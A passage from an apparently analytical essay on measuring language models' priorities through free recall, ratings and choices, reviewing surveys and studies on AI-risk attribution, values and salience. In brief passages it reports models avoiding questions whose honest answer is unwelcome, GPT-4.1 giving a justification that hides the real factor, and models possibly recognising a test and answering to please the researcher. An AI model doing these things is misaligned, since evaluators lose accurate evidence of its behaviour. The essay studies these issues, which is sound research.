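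The 25% that each of the four causes would get from random choice is a weak baseline. Counting how often texts about human extinction from AI attribute it to each cause would be more informative. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo training data and the developers' alignment choices. Of the models' brief explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

The models' probabilities were only moderately repeatable from a single run, but more so when averaged over several. Kauk reports an intraclass correlation of 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the average of five. This is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between models and settings rather than differences between runs. The single-run figure is fairly low partly because the models differed so little from one another. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with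 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question.

Those correlations apply only to the probability. For the cause, all runs agreed in 72% of the combinations of model and setting. If every answer had the same 88% chance of naming loss of control, five runs would all agree only about 53% of the time. Some models must therefore be very consistent while others change their answer from run to run, so the overall 88% shouldn't be treated as the rate for any particular model.

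The models also had to answer in JSON. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* found that this format made one-word answers more uniform. Kauk used only one English wording, so the study can't show how much the result depends on the wording. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimated risk, but more expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk's statistical model puts the estimate at 7.0% for a model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens and 13.2% for one priced at $16. The difference might reflect the models' capabilities, training data or tuning.

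One arXiv search found no study that asks models an open-ended question about AI risks, but it could easily have missed one. Two surveys of people show what such a study might look like and why supplying the options matters.

In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. The table compares the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people could choose up to three causes from a list.

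| Cause | Named freely, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The categories do not match exactly, since the British survey grouped other weapons of mass destruction with nuclear weapons. But AI's share nearly doubled when it appeared on a list, even though people in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen only about two causes each, compared with three in the open survey. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that naming it will make them look silly. Similarly, a model could choose loss of control from Kauk's list but seldom name it when asked an open question.

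The British answers also show that merging categories can change which one comes first. Climate change came first when the researchers kept the categories separate. When they merged related categories, 75% of people had named nuclear weapons or other kinds of war, and 65% had named climate change or other environmental problems.

Respondents could name only a limited number of causes, so naming one left less room for others, as in ChatGPT's lists of three problems. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party had not raised concerns about it in its manifesto. Rethink Priorities cautions against reading much into this, and suggests that these voters may have had room to name AI because fewer of them named climate change.

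A researcher could give a model the British question and use the human answers as a conditional baseline. Suppose that the model names AI in 60 of 100 lists. The difference in log-odds from the British rate of 9% would be

ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 2.7

This would show that the model names AI far more often than British adults did in 2024, but not that it names AI more often than AI appears in its training text. Those adults did not write most of that text, and articles about extinction may discuss AI much more than the public does.

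AI researchers' answers would give a different baseline. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, the main coder, reports that 10.6% of the answers concerned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Alignment and control came up in 4.0%, and existential risk in 3.4%.

Existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, which Karanam treats as a correction to media coverage of extinction. But its rank depends partly on the codebook, which had separate codes for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment. Combining those four would give a share of up to 10.4%, almost as high as the share for malicious use. That is an upper limit because some answers received more than one code, and the percentages for all the topics add up to about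 137%.

The researchers were also asked only what worried them most. One who named misinformation might still consider extinction a serious possibility, and the AI researchers in Kauk's comparison gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median probability of 5%. The 88% for loss of control among models doesn't contradict the 3.4% for existential risk among researchers, because the models were told to assume a catastrophe and name its most likely cause, while the researchers had to bring up such a catastrophe without being asked about it.

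A fair comparison would require asking models the same question the researchers answered and coding the replies with the same codebook. A model might list six concerns where a person writes a sentence about one, so the comparison should score only the first concern or limit the length of the reply. It should also keep "nothing" as a possible answer, since 1.4% of the researchers said they had no concerns.

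### Honesty and other values

The One-Word Census provides the clearest open result about values. When Parikh asked models to name a virtue, the most common answer was "honesty", at 23%. Virtue was one of the least concentrated of the 96 categories. The top answers for reptile and sound were slightly more common, at 27% and 29%.

Individual models may answer consistently even though the pooled figure is low. On average across the categories, GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.6 different answers in eight runs and Claude Opus 4.5 about 1.2. If models are as consistent about virtues, one might nearly always name honesty and another courage, and the pooled figure would not show either pattern. Parikh has published every answer, so researchers can check individual models. Agreement between models may also be growing. In categories where the most common answer takes 40% or less, the newest models from the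 major developers gave less unusual answers than the oldest, averaging 2.51 bits of surprise compared with 2.90.

Word frequency would be a poor baseline for this question, because words such as "love" and "hope" have many other uses. A better baseline would be a count of passages that give examples of virtues. Many of these probably repeat the four classical virtues of prudence, justice, fortitude and temperance, which don't include honesty. Models could then list "honesty" more often than the baseline predicts, giving it a positive residual. That could reflect a priority, but it could also come from post-training, because a developer's example answers may describe the assistant as honest. Parikh also put the question to open models after each stage of training, so those answers could show when "honesty" became common.

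Virtues also differ somewhat from values, and Wigler and Tsfasman's questions allow a wider range of answers. One asks what ten wishes a model would make, and another what it would do if it could retire with no obligations. Neither mentions values, so a model can't answer by reciting a familiar list of virtues. But its answer may be just as conventional, such as a wish for world peace.

Their results suggest that models agree little on questions this broad. They count the meaning of life among the broadest of their 100 general prompts, those for which models produced many different concepts. For the broadest group of 13 prompts, the models' rankings overlapped only 1.09 times as much as shuffled ones, compared with 6.52 times for the narrowest group. An average across models would therefore describe any one of them poorly.

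When Wigler and Tsfasman gave models invented personalities and the 100 prompts, a simple classifier was 88% accurate at identifying which of the nine models had produced a set of concepts. This supports the assumption that lists reflect something lasting about a model. However, the invented personalities also changed the answers. For the retirement question, the similarity between different models' rankings rose by 0.138, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the models shared a personality. A value that appears under only one personality is therefore weak evidence of a general priority.

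Other research on models' values gives the models a set of possible answers. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a 42-question survey with 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and morality. They also mention that *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models. Such surveys can reveal positions that open questions might miss. For example, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism, a value they might never have named in a list.

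In a second questionnaire from the same study, the eight models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than the average human did. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, but the post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. Post-training might therefore make a model describe the world's problems more gravely or list more of them. Asking both versions an open question about those problems would show whether post-training also changes which ones they name.

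## Comparing residuals with statements and choices

If an item's residual reflects a priority, it should be related to how the model rates that item and whether it chooses that item over others. Some disagreement is normal, though, because the model is in a different situation for each measure.

### What each measure holds fixed

In free recall, the model has to produce every item itself, and a short list has room for only some of them. A rating request supplies the item, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have named it unprompted. But rating one item highly doesn't require rating another lower, so the model can give every value on a list 9 out of 10. A choice makes the model trade one item off against another, but the researcher decides how much of each is involved, and those amounts can determine the result.

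Suppose that a clinic uses a model to answer its phone, and a researcher measures how the model treats honesty and privacy. (The figures are invented.)

| Measure | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's lists that name it | 90% | 5% |
| Share of human lists that name it | 80% | 8% |
| Residual, in log-odds | 0.81 | −0.50 |
| Average rating out of 10 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Choices won when the model can confirm or decline to say | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
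| Choices won when the model can confirm or lie | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

In both sets of choices, an employer calls to ask whether an employee is a patient. In the first set, the model can confirm it or decline to say, and it always protects privacy by declining. Yet it seldom names privacy as a value, and privacy's residual is negative. These results are compatible because the model mostly names character traits when asked about important values, whereas the call puts a patient's medical information at risk.

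In the second set, the model can protect the patient only by lying, and it chooses honesty 85 times. In the first set, it had to give up either a lot of privacy or very little honesty, since declining to answer isn't lying. Either set alone would give a researcher a clear ranking of the two values, but the two rankings would be opposite. Averaging over thousands of dilemmas reduces this problem, but the average still depends on which dilemmas are included.

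### Salience inferred from summaries

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* compares what models treat as important when summarising with what they rate as important. It assumes that models drop the least important information first when a summary must be short. Thirteen models summarised clinical trial abstracts, sections of papers on computational linguistics and astrophysics, and meeting transcripts. They wrote five summaries of each text at each of five target lengths, from 10 to 200 words.

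To score the summaries, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that a summary might answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" They merged questions with the same meaning, which left 10 to 21 for each type of text. Another model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into separate claims. A question's salience score is the average share of those claims that the summaries support. If a summary supports three of an answer's six claims, it scores 0.5 for that question.

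The models also rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. They did this five times, with the questions in a different order each time. On average, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with the scores from the summaries. In the main results, the correlations ranged from 0.12 for an OLMo model to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

One reason for the mismatch is that the ratings were inconsistent. Two sets of ratings from the same model had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.98 for two sets of summary scores. This noise limits how strongly the ratings can correlate with any other measure. The ratings also concern types of text in general, whereas each summary concerns one particular document.

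The summary scores may also measure something other than importance. A baseline that selected text at random produced scores with a consistency of 0.92, and these agreed with experts' ratings almost as well as the models' scores did (0.22 against an average of 0.24). Much of the consistency must therefore come from the documents. The comparison used the 200-word summaries, and the trial abstracts average only 290 words, so even a random selection would keep most of an abstract. Subtracting the random baseline's score from each model's score would be useful, for much the same reason that frequency-adjusted recall subtracts a frequency baseline.

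The study also reports that frequency alone doesn't predict salience. Only 26% of the trial abstracts mention adverse effects, but the summaries consistently kept them. However, the salience score averages only over documents that contain the topic, so a topic's rarity can't directly lower its score. And the study measures frequency in the collection, not in the models' training text.

### Stated principles and decisions in context

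In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases, then tested the same principles in specific cases. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then chose to swerve a driverless car away from five pedestrians when doing so would hit one other person, but not when it would hit two.

The gap is the absolute difference between how often a model chose a principle in general and how often it did so in context. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because that model gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

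These averages probably overstate the inconsistency. Refusing to kill two people doesn't contradict a willingness to kill one. Another general question asks whether "people" put looks before money when choosing a partner, so the answer reflects a belief about people rather than the model's own preference. Chance also raises the averages, because absolute differences can't be negative and so don't cancel out. A model that chose at random between two principles in ten general prompts and ten specific ones would show an average gap of about 0.18.

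One result from the dating question matters for interpreting stated preferences. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it answered as a man called Peter, and the richer one when it answered as a woman called Kate with the same looks and income. When Gu and colleagues asked it to justify Kate's choice, it cited long-term compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

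Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that the gap between the values models state and the values they favor in dilemmas depends heavily on whether models can stay neutral. They tested 24 models with the 16 values and 3,000 of the dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues. In some conditions, a model could also answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. Mahajan and colleagues removed those answers before ranking the values, then calculated the rank correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking from the dilemmas.

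| Direct questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Two options | Higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

They attribute the rise to neutral answers, which filter out comparisons in which the model has no strong preference. Without that option, the model has to pick between values it treats as equal, and its answer adds noise to the ranking. The new questions may also have contributed, because they were about which value should take priority in a conflict, while one of the original questions was about which was "more important to uphold".

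The drop in the last row comes from a shortage of usable answers, because variants of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. The stated rankings can have the same problem, since models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the direct questions. If a model is neutral on 95% of the 1,200 direct questions, only 60 comparisons remain, which is seven or eight for each value.

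Forced choices can produce a complete ranking even when the model has few firm preferences. Researchers should therefore ask each question with and without a neutral option. Choosing privacy is stronger evidence of a priority if the model still chooses it when it could answer "it depends".

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and consistently did so for the Claude models. Evidently, the models don't decide simply by applying the rankings they state.

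### What counts as a real consequence

In all of those dilemmas, nothing happens after the model answers. Wang and colleagues instead had twenty models carry out their choices. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer. In the third, it chose between two professional tasks and began work on one. The researchers stopped that work after 300 tokens to save money, but they hadn't told the models this beforehand.

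The most and least preferred types of question were typically over 600 rating points apart, so a model would choose the favourite in about 97% of direct comparisons. All twenty models also tended to avoid questions for which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These questions scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model would choose them over those about 14% of the time. A model could list honesty as its first value in every run and still show this pattern, because it can choose a different question without lying.

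The closest published evidence that what models produce freely predicts what they choose comes from Wang and colleagues. They let models write about any topic, and 84% of the 400 essays had a contemplative tone, with memory and attention among the most common themes. The researchers then wrote 20 questions designed to elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine categories of real questions from Quora.

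This result is still far from being evidence for residuals. The study didn't adjust for how often the themes occur in text. A language model also helped write the 20 questions, while people wrote the others. The models generally preferred well-written questions, so some of their preference for the 20 may have been for the prose. Comparing these questions with equally polished ones on other subjects would separate the effect of the subject from that of the prose.

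Wang and colleagues argue that the choices have real consequences because each one determines what the model does next. We don't know whether converting 80 temperatures is a burden for a model as it is for a person, who needs time and patience to do it. But if a priority is a pattern of behaviour, the choices only have to determine what the model does, as they did in this study.

For world problems, the relevant consequences lie outside the conversation. A researcher could truthfully tell the model that $10 will go to whichever of two charities it picks, then make the donation. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which models worked on a task that led to a donation. How long they kept trying depended on who would receive the money. The experiment capped each run at 300 turns, which cut short 106 of the 850 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in the conditions where it kept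 trying longest, so the true differences may be larger than the measured ones.

A model may not believe that the donation is real, or it may recognise an experiment and give the answer it expects the researcher to like. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a problem for their study, because the model actually had to do the task it chose and few of the choices had an obviously right answer. Choices between charities often do have one. For example, a model that suspects a test can easily guess that malaria treatment will look better than an opera house.

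### Why choices are not a perfect standard

Even consistent choices may not predict what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. A scale fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

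The models' entries for preferred outcomes were not measurably better, as they should have been if those outcomes motivated the models. Judges who couldn't see the outcome favoured the entry written for the preferred one 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models had room to improve, because an instruction to make a strong effort raised the figure to 76.8%. Outcomes could also affect quality. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the model's entry to one written with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time.

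The result limits what choices can show but doesn't make them useless. A good assistant should perhaps write an equally good essay whichever charity benefits, while still favouring one when it allocates money. Also, nobody funded anything in the competition. The apparent conflict with *Value Leakage* may come from the measure, since persistence at a task and the quality of a short text reflect different kinds of effort. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues found a similar division in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). Models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

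A choice also depends on what the model believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four models, counting GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning separately, decided whether patients had a disease, with the option to defer. The models also gave the probability of disease in each case, without which their decisions would reveal much less about their priorities. If a model puts that probability at 20% and diagnoses the disease rather than ruling it out, it treats a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harms are equal at that ratio (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

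The costs that the models reported matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while the costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred from the decisions matched between 61% and 82%. Some of this advantage is automatic, since they seem to have tested the inferred costs on the same decisions they used to estimate them. Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the inferred costs, which is more worrying for a choice task. The models became less willing to defer, even when they had provided the probability themselves.

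The same issue would affect a choice between funding pandemic preparedness and flood defences. A model might pick pandemic preparedness because it gives pandemics more weight or because it predicts the money would achieve more there. Stating that each project would save 100 lives removes that ambiguity, but the medical results suggest that adding the number might also change the weights.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate preferences and decision habits together. Their statistical model allows for limited planning, a tendency to repeat earlier moves and occasional random choices. They applied it to three games in which a player's own payoff competes with other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests didn't consistently predict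 play in the games, but a model fitted to one game predicted play in the others with some success. The best available standard for comparison is therefore a set of choices from several situations, with evidence that they predict one another.

### A direct test of the three measures

A direct test would measure the same items in all three ways and see whether the recall results help to predict choices. For 40 world problems, it could run as follows:

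1. Choose the problems from an independent source before asking the model anything.
2. Collect lists with 20 wordings of the open question, and calculate each problem's mention share and residual.
3. Ask the model to rate each problem in a separate conversation, again with 20 wordings.
4. Have the model allocate money between every pair of problems. With 780 pairs, both orders and five scenarios, this takes 7,800 choices. Repeat some with a neutral option and some with a real donation.
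5. Fit the prediction to half the wordings and scenarios, and test it on the other half. Then repeat the test with ten of the problems left out of the fitting.

Without the last step, a result can depend on a phrase that both prompts share. If the open question and the budget scenario both mention "humanity", the word might favour the same problems in each. Leaving out whole problems is a stricter test than leaving out pairs. Climate change appears in 39 pairs, so if only some of them are left out, a prediction could rely on how often climate change wins in the rest.

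The prediction can take the form of a regression. For problems i and j, with i listed first,

log-odds of choosing i = c + m(Mᵢ − Mⱼ) + f(Fᵢ − Fⱼ) + s(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)

where M is the log-odds of a mention, F is the log10 corpus count, S is the rating, and c is the advantage of being listed first. The regression finds the values of c, m, f and s that best fit the choices.

It may seem natural to add the residual and see whether the prediction improves, but it never will. The residual is calculated from M and F, so it contains nothing that they don't already supply. The useful question is whether the regression combines M and F in the same way as the residual does. That happens when f equals −b × m, where b is the slope of the frequency baseline. With the marginal slope of 0.67 from the worked example, the possible results include these:

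| m | f | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.40 | The residual combines mentions and frequency correctly |
| 0.60 | 0 | Raw mentions predict choices best, so the adjustment adds noise |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | Frequent problems win more often, so the adjustment removes useful information |
| 0 | 0 | Recall and frequency add nothing to the ratings |

The third result is quite likely if people write more about what they care about and the model learned its priorities from them. To compare the scores directly, the researcher can predict the held-out choices from ratings alone, from ratings and raw mentions, and from ratings and residuals. The residual is useful only if ratings and residuals predict the choices better than ratings and raw mentions do.

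The number of problems limits the test far more than the number of choices does. The 7,800 choices make each problem's choice weight more precise, but the sample size for the correlation is the 40 problems. After controlling for frequency and ratings, the correlation between mention rates and choice weights has to exceed about 0.32 to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 problems, it would have to exceed 0.47.

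With an open model, a researcher could also look for the preference inside the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in the internal activity of two models that predicts which tasks they choose and tracks those preferences as they change between prompts. If a similar direction existed for world problems, the researcher could check whether residuals or ratings match it more closely. The researcher would still need to validate the direction against the model's choices, so it couldn't replace them.

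### Correcting for unreliable measures

A weak correlation between two measures may only mean that one of them is noisy. The standard correction for this is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability here is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items. We can try the formula on figures from the summary experiment. The last column is approximate because it applies the formula to averages over the four types of text.

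| Model | Reliability of ratings | Reliability of summary scores | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The correction raises the overall average from 0.33 to about 0.50. Unreliable ratings therefore explain some of the mismatch, but much of it remains. The study reports that stronger models' ratings match their summaries better, but after correction the smaller Llama model does slightly better than the larger one. The larger model's original advantage seems to come from more consistent ratings, not from having more information about its own summaries.

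The reliabilities used to correct a correlation have to describe the same amount of data as the correlation itself. If one set of ratings has a reliability of 0.45, the average of five sets has a reliability of about 0.80, so using the single-set figure to correct a correlation between averages would correct too much. Reliability should also be estimated from different wordings of the prompt, not from repeated runs of one wording.

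The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same odd phrase raises both an item's mention share and its rating, the observed correlation is too high and the correction raises it further. The correction also widens the confidence interval by the same factor as the correlation, and with few items it can produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible. It does not establish what a measure means. The random baseline's summary scores had a reliability of 0.92, though no model had judged anything to be important.

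Residuals need the correction more than mention shares do, because subtracting a baseline removes real differences between items but leaves all the sampling error. If the mention log-odds have reliability ρ and frequency explains a share R² of their variation, the reliability of the residual is

(ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

This assumes that the frequency counts contain no errors. If ρ is 0.90, the residual's reliability is 0.86 with the marginal counts in the worked example, which explain 28% of the variation, but only 0.50 with the conditional counts, which explain 80%. A better-fitting baseline therefore leaves a less reliable residual, and a study may need many more wordings to measure it well.

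### When the measures disagree

Dividing items by whether their residual and choice weight are high or low gives four combinations.

| | High choice weight | Low choice weight |
|---|---|---|
| **High residual** | Probably a priority | A habit of naming the item |
| **Low residual** | A priority that recall misses or the baseline removes | No sign of a priority |

If an item has a high residual and the model also tends to choose it, the simplest explanation is that the model gives the item priority. This holds even if the cause is ordinary, such as example answers that praised climate action, because the definition concerns what the model does and not how it came to do it. The conclusion would be weaker if the cause affected only the experiment, for example if the model favors climate change in both tasks because it is the respectable answer. Choices in which the respectable answer is less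 obvious would help to test this.

A high residual with a low choice weight suggests that the model lists the item for reasons other than priority, such as typicality or a stock phrase. The researcher should first check that the choice could have revealed a priority. The village council example could not, because $10,000 would barely affect climate change, however much the model prioritized it. If the model still doesn't choose climate change when the options would do equal good, the residual probably reflects a naming habit.

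When the residual is low and the choice weight is high, the raw mention share helps explain why. If the model often names the item but people do too, the baseline has probably subtracted a priority that the model shares with them. If the model rarely names it, as with privacy in the clinic, the item may be too obvious to mention or may fall outside the question's category. A high rating would support either explanation. Relying on residuals could do the most harm with this combination, because a researcher might conclude that a model doesn't care about something it protects in every decision.

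If both are low, there is little reason to think the item is a priority, at least in the decisions tested. It might still take priority in other circumstances, as nuclear safety might after an accident.

Many items will be close to the dividing lines, and some will be in the wrong cell by chance. If the residuals have a reliability of 0.50 and both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, about a quarter of the items will have a residual with the wrong sign. A scatter plot with intervals for each item is therefore safer than a table of four groups.

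### Whether residuals add information

The best argument for measuring recall is that people who ask a model for something like a plan to improve public health usually won't supply a list of options. If the model never names antimicrobial resistance, the problem gets no money, even if the model would choose it over every alternative in a direct comparison. Research on human decisions similarly distinguishes generating options from choosing among them. Ratings and forced choices supply the options, so they can't measure which ones a model would name.

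Recall also avoids the order effects of forced choices, and the researcher doesn't have to decide what to do with thousands of neutral answers. The models preferred questions based on their own free writing, which suggests that unprompted output can carry over into choices. If frequency multiplies the effect of value, as it seemed to in the experiment on human recall, subtracting frequency is the right way to isolate value.

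Most of this supports counting mentions, though, not adjusting the counts. The person who wants a health plan is affected by whether the model names antimicrobial resistance at all, not by whether it names it more often than the term's frequency in text predicts. The adjustment is useful only if it improves predictions or helps explain where a pattern comes from, and nobody seems to have shown that it improves predictions.

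The case against residuals is currently stronger. They combine two quantities that a researcher could use separately, they are noisier than the mention shares they come from, and a good conditional baseline may remove the priorities that matter most. Residuals can also be large where there is no plausible priority, as with "oak". Even preferences measured with direct choices did not affect the quality of the models' writing, so a more indirect measure probably would not predict a wide range of behaviour. A researcher who wants to know how a model would divide a budget can ask it to divide several, and a high residual is at most a reason to include an item in that experiment.
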